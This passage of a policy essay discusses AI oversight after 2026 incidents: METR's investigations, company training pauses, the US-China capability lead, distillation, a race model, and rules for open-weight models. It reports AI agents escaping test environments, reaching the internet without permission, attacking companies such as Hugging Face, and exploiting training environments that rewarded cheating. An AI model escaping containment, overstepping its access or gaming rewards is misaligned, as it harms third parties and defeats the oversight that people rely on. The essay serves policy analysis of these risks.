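But a company can report only what its responsible staff know about, and at OpenAI the information didn't reach the managers who needed it. The reporting duty would also have to cover near misses, such as an agent gaining internet access without permission. A rule limited to catastrophes as the state laws define them would not have covered any of the cases described here. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, and that METR says it has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

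Embedded evaluators with an employee's level of access could check whether containment and reporting rules work in practice. METR's recent investigations suggest what such evaluators could achieve and how much that depends on the terms they work under. METR's team spent six days on site at OpenAI, all after the attack. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and excluded both the earlier incidents during training and its own handling of the affair. It could also remove any information that wasn't already public, although METR said it had disclosed every important removal. The investigators wrote that, while drafting, they had kept in mind that they might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

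Anthropic has given outside reviewers different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. It shared much more for a later study of how fast its research was moving, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). With that access, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

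The public couldn't check most of the reasoning behind that wider study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing it would have shown other developers how to speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, and it is an argument for giving evaluators a legal right of access, since they could then give secret evidence to the government without publishing it. They would still struggle with the amount of evidence. At OpenAI, METR had so many long records to read that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

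Regulators could also demand a safety case, a written argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough to begin. Before its July tests, OpenAI might have had to show that the agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. Its staff had seen agents do both in May, so an accurate safety case would have failed. Anthropic's safety case might have repeated the mistaken belief that the environment was closed, so someone independent would have had to test the connection.

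### Pauses that no law required

Both companies slowed their own work after the incidents. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company kept many other projects paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

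Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and later paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already spent about a month in the spring repairing its training environments, after finding that some of them rewarded cheating. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that around 150 product engineers moved to security and related teams. Anthropic says this reorganisation began in April, before it knew about the break-ins. It was therefore taking security seriously months earlier, but it says this work missed the tests run by outside companies.

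These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. OpenAI said its response had delayed research at significant cost. But both companies acted only after their models had attacked someone, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic revealed its training pause only at the end of August. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. Outsiders had no way to check either pause while it was happening.

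Disclosure was voluntary as well, and Anthropic might not have searched its records if OpenAI had kept quiet. A less open company, or one under more financial pressure, could have stayed silent. The September accord covers accidents of this kind, but it is also voluntary. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development across the industry.

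The 2026 cases strongly support a legal duty to report incidents and to let independent reviewers check containment. They give less support to a government power to order pauses, since two companies paused without being ordered to. That power would matter more if a developer had a serious accident and refused to stop.

### Kimi K3 and accidents in Chinese laboratories

Chinese models can misbehave in tests too. On 6 August, the American start-up Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a closed environment during a hacking test. The model found an open route to the internet and copied answers from public sites such as GitHub. Moon (2026) points out in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* that the model attacked nobody.

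Frontier Security ran the test itself using Inspect, a free tool from UK AISI, though several outlets described the incident as an escape from a British government test environment. Frontier Security said that it had kept Inspect's default settings and that these contained a leak. 衡宇 reports that UK AISI rejected this account, saying that users have to configure the tool for their own needs.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the escape suggested that Kimi K3 lacks the internal safeguards of other advanced models. That is hard to accept given the summer's other incidents, in which American models went on to attack real companies, though they were running without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3 attacked no one, but that isn't reassuring, because it could get the answers without an attack. A fair comparison would give each model the same test with the same open route.

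The escape is also no evidence of how safe Moonshot's own laboratory is, because Frontier Security was testing a model that anyone can use. If a similar accident happened in a Chinese laboratory, the public might well never hear of it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but learned that the agents were OpenAI's only when OpenAI disclosed it. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of their break-ins from Anthropic. A foreign company attacked by a Chinese developer's agents might not notice, and if it did, it probably couldn't identify the attacker.

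Moonshot itself didn't announce the Kimi K3 escape. Chinese media covered it openly, so the subject isn't taboo, but reporting an American company's findings about a published model is easier than admitting that a Chinese laboratory has hacked someone abroad. China's Framework 3.0 lists such escapes as a danger, but it is only guidance. A laboratory might tell Beijing about an accident without telling anyone else.

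The lack of reported accidents in Chinese laboratories is therefore weak evidence that they are safer, and counting published incidents makes the more open American companies look worse. If American rules punished companies for every incident they disclosed, companies would have less reason to search their records as Anthropic did. A reporting duty would work better if it were lenient with companies that report incidents promptly and harsh with those that conceal them.

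## Whether oversight costs America its lead, and whether that makes AI less safe

Containment standards, incident reports and outside evaluators all take up developers' time. Many opponents of regulation fear that this would slow American developers and let Chinese developers catch up, which would raise total risk.

### How long the lead is

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May by taking the highest-scoring open-weight model and counting back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

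This method is lenient toward open models, since it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. They give two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. American companies don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

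The lag of Chinese models, open or closed, is a slightly different quantity. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months, also from Epoch AI, and adds its own guess of two more months because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their strongest models internally for months before release.

After releases by Moonshot and Alibaba in July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that America's lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article, as the article discloses. Later tests did not confirm so small a gap in hacking, where CAISI still found a gap of about four months in September.

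The maximum length of the federal review is a modest share of any of the longer estimates:

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Share that a 30-day delay would use up |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 25% |
| Open-weight models, stricter test (Epoch AI) | 6 months | 17% |
| Chinese models (Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk) | 7 months | 14% |
| Chinese models, allowing for unreleased American ones (ChinaTalk) | 9 months | 11% |

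If the lead really were a few weeks, a single review could use up all of it.

### What a 30-day review delays

The percentages in the table overstate the loss, because a company can train its next model while officials test the finished one. Suppose it finishes a model every four months, in January, May and September, and each review delays release by a month. The public gets the models in February, June and October, still four months apart. Each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't accumulate, and the company's research stays on schedule. The delay may be shorter than a month, since companies already run their own tests before release.

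The August framework could slow research by limiting employees' access to a model during the review, since they may need that model to help build the next one. METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. At that rate, losing all help from AI for 30 days would set the company back about half a month. It would still have its older models, so the loss should be smaller.

A later release also delays revenue. ChinaTalk expects longer delays to cost American companies some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

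Estimates of the cost of compliance are rough, and the federal review is too new for anyone outside the companies to know what it costs. The most explicit figure is still Scott Alexander's guess of 1% to 2% of training costs, which it is possible to convert into time. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth about 3.25 months. A developer that loses a share *x* of its computing power then loses

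3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − *x*)) months.

A loss of 2% shortens the lead by about three days. In Alexander's most pessimistic case, ten expensive measures double the cost of training and shorten the lead by 3.25 months, which would be most of it if the lead were four months. The formula's accuracy depends on IFP's estimate, but it suggests that light rules shorten the lead by days and very heavy ones by months. Abiri's objection that well-designed rules slow developers very little is therefore plausible for the present review and much less so for a strict cap on computing power.

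Some proposals would slow development on purpose. Amodei wants legislation with "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors. ChinaTalk considers limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research, and concludes that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

### Chips and rented computing power

The second link assumes that the pace of American research largely determines the size of the gap. Computing power probably matters more than the review does. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI, though the company competes with Chinese developers and benefits from restrictions on their access to chips.

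American law has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Data centres abroad that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

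The government has been slow to enforce the existing controls, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, rents out computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to impose restrictions, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

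By the formula above, a rule that cut Chinese developers' computing power by a tenth would lengthen the American lead by about half a month, roughly five times as much as a 2% compliance cost would shorten it. The November rule may achieve more or less, depending on whether data centres check their customers' identities and whether officials act on what they learn.

The administration has other reasons for not pressing China harder. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China a fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, and that his government had so far declined to sanction companies for copying American models. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. If the government tolerates these losses for the sake of trade, it could also accept a delay of a few days for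 safety testing.

### How much Chinese developers copy

Chinese developers also learn from American models, most directly through distillation. American companies and politicians say this explains much of China's recent progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic made that case in July when it asked for tighter export controls. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee went further in November, claiming that China was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

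The companies' records show copying on a large scale. In February, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for about 13 million, mostly on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. It is hard to infer from these counts how much the Chinese developers' models improved.

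IFP tried to estimate the benefit by starting with the 13-month lead that computing power alone should give American developers. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate how much of that lead Chinese developers had recovered, and arrived at about 6.5 months, or half. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, which gives the estimate mild support. But ChinaTalk calls the underlying evidence scarce and says that other estimates vary a good deal.

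ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A follower can distill the leader's model, buy the kind of training data the leader used months later at a much lower price, read about techniques that have already worked, or steal secrets. The writer suspects that together these are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

Others give Chinese engineers more credit for making better use of scarce chips. ChinaTalk responds by citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason for laboratories with less computing power to find better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Useful Chinese methods also spread to American companies. These are fair reasons to doubt a lasting Chinese advantage in efficiency, but they don't show how much of any particular model came from copying.

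Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within about four months, although Anthropic had never released Mythos Preview to the public. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese progress is mostly copied, but it isn't conclusive, because Z.ai could have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale and had similar hacking ability. The case suggests that keeping one model private is not enough to prevent copying when a competitor sells a similar one.

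American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and using filters to detect people who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways round these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to prevent the distillation of coding ability, because the customer still receives the finished code and sees each action the model took. Another developer can train on those and check the code by running it.

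The new defences could help settle the dispute. If they hold and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, distillation was probably important. If Chinese models keep pace, their developers either needed American outputs less than Anthropic says or found other ways to get them.

### What a delayed release does to Chinese models

If Chinese developers depend on American releases, a review that delays an American model also delays its imitators. Let the lag between public releases be *G* months and let a review delay the American release by *d* months. If Chinese developers lose a fraction *k* of that delay because they have to wait for something to copy, the new lag is

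*G* − (1 − *k*)*d*

A one-month delay cuts a four-month lag to three months if *k* is 0, because the Chinese model still comes out on its original date. The lag falls to 3.5 months if *k* is one half and stays at four if *k* is 1. The American company continues its research during the delay, so its unreleased models gain *kd* months on their Chinese rivals. This is why ChinaTalk suggests that release delays might even widen the true gap.

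IFP's estimate that copying may have recovered half of a 13-month lead doesn't give a value for *k*, because a developer that has to wait a month for a new American model can keep learning from the old ones and doing its own research. ChinaTalk's example, in which a six-month delay deprives Chinese developers of about six months of fresh models to learn from, comes close to assuming that *k* is 1. The true value is probably lower and may vary by skill and be higher in coding, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most.

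Any value above 0 gives American regulators some influence over models they cannot review. Delaying a dangerous capability in the United States would also delay it somewhat in downloadable models, so attackers who switched to those models would get less help for a while. But every American release also helps the followers. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

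### Why a smaller lead might be dangerous

A shorter American lead gives defenders less time to repair software flaws. If a review kept a model from trusted partners for a month without slowing Chinese developers, a four-month head start would shrink to three. Officials could avoid most of this loss by letting partners start work during the review.

Some people fear a Chinese lead because they expect whichever country first builds much more capable AI to dominate the other. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in model capability would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so little. These are reasonable questions about a lead of a few months, but they have less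 force if self-improving AI can turn a short lead into a long one, as many who worry about a Chinese lead expect.

Competition may also make the leader careless. *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains a simple mathematical model of this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

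- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

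Suppose the leader's capability is 0.4 higher than its only rival's, and the rival takes no precautions. The leader wins as long as its safety level stays below 0.4. If it chooses a level just under 0.4, the chance of disaster is just over 60%.

A rival that dropped all precautions would be certain to cause a disaster if it won, so unless enmity is at its maximum, it would prefer to lose to a fairly careful leader. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can win only with a level below *s* − 0.4, which is also the most it can expect to gain. By letting the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to compete as long as

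*s* − 0.4 ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.4 / *e*

A leader with an advantage of Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of hostility. If Δ is 0.4, reducing *e* from 1 to one half raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of a disaster to 20%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

The outcome critics fear is easy to reproduce in the model. If oversight cut the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.3 at maximum enmity, the leader would have to reduce safety to be sure of winning, and the chance of a disaster would rise from 60% to 70%. If the advantage stayed at 0.4 but a law forced the leader up to a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.1, and the chance of a disaster would be just over 90%.

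But the nearest competitor of an American company is usually another American company. Suppose, with *e* still at 1, that one American company leads a second by only 0.02 and a Chinese company by 0.4. Without rules, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.02 without risking its lead, so a disaster is 98% likely. If a law requires a safety level of 0.39 from both American companies, the leader still beats the Chinese company, even if the Chinese company takes no precautions, and the chance of a disaster falls to 61%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their model. One-sided regulation helps here because it stops the American companies from undercutting each other on safety. It backfires only if it requires more safety than the leader can maintain while staying ahead of the Chinese company.

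Their most surprising result is that more information can make a disaster more likely. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* equal to 1, the chance of a disaster is one half if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and two-thirds if both teams know both. Public rankings of Chinese and American models might therefore make a race more dangerous, though they might also calm one if officials would otherwise think the rival was closer than it is.

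### What the race model leaves out

These percentages illustrate how the incentives work rather than predict outcomes, since nobody can measure a real company's safety level as 0.4. The model also assumes that the race ends when one developer wins, and it counts only a disaster caused by the winner. Real AI does harm before then, through misuse and accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and developers sometimes learn from that harm.

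In the model, every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount, but real precautions vary in how much they slow development. Better security for model weights can protect a lead by keeping spies out, while a sealed test environment takes some staff time but hardly slows training.

For American policy, the model's most important omission is copying. Each team's capability is fixed at the start, so the follower gains nothing from the leader's work. If Chinese developers do depend on American releases, a leader that slows down may slow its rival too, and can then reasonably choose more safety than Δ/*e*.

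A more recent model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute adds the harm from losing control of AI and uncertainty about whether the winner gains anything. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four outcomes. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that carries over to the real world, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing may do more to make an American slowdown safe than further export controls would. But a laggard without enough chips may be unable to overtake the leader even if it tries.

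### How large a lead is large enough

Amodei accepts that the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, but stressed that this did not mean halting training. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible through chip controls and measures against distillation.

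He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. But the lead is about seven months by Epoch AI's measure, or nine with ChinaTalk's adjustment. So by his rule, democracies acting alone could not gain even one year unless the lead grew or Chinese developers also slowed down. A 30-day review would use only a small part of the lead.

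Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy American officials. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could be comfortable slowing down. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

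Qian thinks people still worry about China, despite evidence that its models are behind, because they keep finding other Chinese strengths to worry about. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into frontier models. People also point to researchers who have gone home to China, but of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

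Her evidence for what officials think comes from conversations. Wanting some margin is sensible when estimates of the lead range from weeks to nine months, but people who use the lead as a reason to delay regulation should be able to say how large a lead would change their minds. Trump's position makes that difficult. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If winning is everything, no lead looks large enough to allow even a one-week review.

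### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition has already changed at least one company's safety policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

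This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where the size of its lead determines how many precautions it can take without falling behind. The change is also fairly strong evidence because Anthropic has promoted itself as the careful company and had an obvious reason to keep the pledge if it thought it could. Some voluntary restraint continued after the change, as Anthropic's pauses that summer showed.

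OpenAI and Google are the main competitors that could overtake Anthropic during a pause, and American law applies to both. A rule that made all three pause under the same conditions would remove most of the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge. Chinese developers could still continue, but they would start several months behind.

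## Whether the review could be extended to Chinese and open-weight models

Many of the problems with American oversight come from the models it leaves out. One obvious remedy is for officials to test any sufficiently capable model, wherever its developer is based and whether or not its weights are public. Several people proposed this in the summer of 2026. Others wanted to ban Chinese models, and much of the technology industry argued that open models make AI safer.

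### Passing a test to enter the American market

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would require every model to comply with American safety rules to have access to the American market. A model that failed would be illegal there. He compares Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems, with the newer Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta plans to publish. He sees no sense in exempting the newer model from the tests that the older one needed, since publishing its weights doesn't make it less likely to escape.

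A common objection is that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, so testing the official version shows little about the version a criminal would use. MacCarthy himself gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by distilling them or by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples). That is true, but it is harder to do unnoticed, because customers usually fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the training data and close the account.

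Officials would therefore have to decide what counts as passing. If they tested an open-weight model as released, they would learn little about misuse by determined criminals. If they removed the safeguards first, any model good enough at hacking would fail, however careful its developer had been. The rule would then limit how capable a published model could be. A model could pass only if its developer kept the dangerous skills out of the weights, as Tencent apparently tried to do with Hy4.

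Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) makes nearly the same case as MacCarthy, so it is hardly independent support, but it gives more detail about the tests, which would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Officials could withdraw a model that had passed if later testing revealed a flaw. The article mentions two candidates to run the system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A draft law called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors.

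The article argues that Beijing could hardly object in principle to such a review, because foreign developers must already satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the Chinese public. This is a good answer to a charge of discrimination, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies would comply. American companies mostly responded to China's rules by staying out of the market.

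In a late July post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2026) called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei doesn't assume that open-weight models would fail, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer. But he concedes that testing "would need to be global" to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

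That concession matters for MacCarthy's plan too, because an American test could keep a dangerous Chinese model away from American businesses while leaving it available to attackers everywhere else. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and data centres are the real enforcement problem. He thinks a market-access rule would help to solve it, because Washington could offer market access in negotiations with Beijing instead of granting it without getting anything in return, as the present exemption does.

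Anthropic would gain if competitors with open-weight models had to pass expensive tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The exemption for weaker models addresses part of this criticism, but it does little for a company such as Nvidia, whose open-weight models might be capable enough to need testing.

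### Banning Chinese models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. Just Security lists a ban on their use in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and an emergency declaration that would let the president block commercial transactions. Officials also considered export controls, which the article calls puzzling because an American company that downloads a Chinese model is importing it.

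The officials' main complaint was that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5 by training Kimi K3 on its outputs. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect. Just Security argues that a company with such a complaint should go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the country. But a model's origins don't determine how much damage it can do, so a ban on copied models would still allow equally dangerous models that developers had built independently.

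A ban on all business use of Chinese models would be broader, but Amodei notes that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". In the earlier formula, such a ban would sharply reduce leakage among ordinary users but barely change it among malicious ones. CAISI's tests suggest that companies like DoorDash take on only a modest extra risk when they switch to Chinese models, so a ban would remove the less important part of the danger. It could also stop a company like Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack.

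Supporters of restrictions also worry about other harms. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "handwavy", because any AI system might have problems that are hard to detect. DoorDash's precautions, which include checking the model files it downloads, reassured him.

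The committees also compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later spent billions of dollars removing. Dependence on models could also become expensive, but the comparison is somewhat misleading. Kim's study of GitHub showed that simple applications can switch models with very little new code. Replacing a model that a company has trained on its own data takes much longer, but still less time than replacing the equipment on thousands of radio towers.

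### Openness as a source of safety

On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

Most of the letter is about competition and cost, but it also argues that openness may be among the most important ways to make AI safe. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders also need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

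Events in 2026 support some of this. CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic could all test Chinese open-weight models without asking the developers, but METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it to.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, they publish a fix, and most users want to install it. If researchers find that a model helps people make exploits, the developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to switch. The letter admits that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

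Amodei disputes the claim about defenders. He expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might quickly help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing defences takes years. He would settle the question by testing. The letter's argument applies better to hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone.

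The letter's signatories call for rigorous evaluation and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but they don't mention China. Just Security quotes them as asking for "proportionate safeguards", though those words don't appear in the version of the letter on Microsoft's website. The signatories could probably accept tests that inform users, but they would find it much harder to accept a test that could stop an American company from publishing its weights.

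Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules which penalise open-weight models would let other countries take the lead in them. This is the leakage argument applied to open models. If an American rule discouraged Nvidia from publishing a model, a company that needed open weights would be more likely to choose Alibaba's. The argument is strong against a rule that binds only American developers, but weaker against one that also keeps untested Chinese models off American hosting sites.

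### Where a rule could take hold

A model passes through several hands between its developer and its users, and American law reaches some of them more easily than others.

| Point of control | Who is within reach of American law | What a rule could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | American companies, and foreign ones with customers or assets in the country | Tests before release | A foreign company that publishes weights and earns nothing in America |
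| Hosting site | Sites such as Hugging Face | Removal of models that fail | Copies already downloaded, and sites abroad |
| Cloud provider | Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Refusal to run models that fail, and checks on customers | Private computers and foreign data centres |
| Business that deploys the model | Companies operating in the United States | Disclosure or replacement of the models in its products | Criminals, and businesses abroad |
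| Government buyer | Federal agencies and their contractors | Purchase of approved models only | Everyone else |

Only a rule on developers can prevent a dangerous release, and its influence on a Chinese company depends on how much that company wants American customers. A start-up that gives its weights away would lose little by being shut out of the American market, but the House report finds that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from their models. Alibaba also kept its latest flagship Qwen model closed, and a company that sells access needs paying customers. If more Chinese developers do the same, the threat of losing the American market will become more effective. That threat still would not prevent the case that worries Amodei most, in which China trains a model in secret for its army and security services.

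A rule could require hosting sites to withhold every capable model until officials had tested it, or it could let them publish models at once and remove those that failed. Withholding a Chinese model gives little protection if a foreign site has already published it, and it makes American defenders wait. Removal lets defenders use new models immediately, but dangerous models also spread before anyone has tested them. Removal seems better for a Chinese model that is already public elsewhere. Testing first makes more sense for an unpublished American model, because the delay can still keep the weights private.

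MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would only stop legitimate Americans because weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though they can't enforce those laws perfectly. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where most people wouldn't look for them.

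An American ban would probably reduce casual misuse. But the harm from AI may depend on a few determined people, and copying a model file is much easier than smuggling a gun. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. A ban would have stopped him only if that reseller, or the computers it used, were within reach of American law.

Cloud companies can better control the use of the largest models, such as the full GLM-5.3, because most lone criminals would have to rent computers to run them. A provider that sells access to a named model knows which model its customers are using and can watch for abuse, but one that only rents out machines may not know what runs on them, and a customer could rename the files to hide which model it is. Smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash are harder to control because they need less hardware.

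The government has other ways to pressure these companies. Lawfare mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

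Businesses that build products on a model are easy to regulate, but their customers often don't know which model a product uses, as users of Anysphere's Composer 2 didn't at first. A law could require companies to list the models in their products, as food companies list ingredients. If officials later found that one of those models was dangerous, customers would know whether it affected them. This would help hospitals and banks protect themselves, but attackers wouldn't disclose which models they use.

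### Testing without permission

CAISI can test published weights without a new law because anyone can download them, and it has done so with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It can also test a model with the safeguards removed to see what a criminal could do with it. In this respect the government has better access to Moonshot's open models than to OpenAI's closed ones, which it can examine without safeguards only if OpenAI cooperates.

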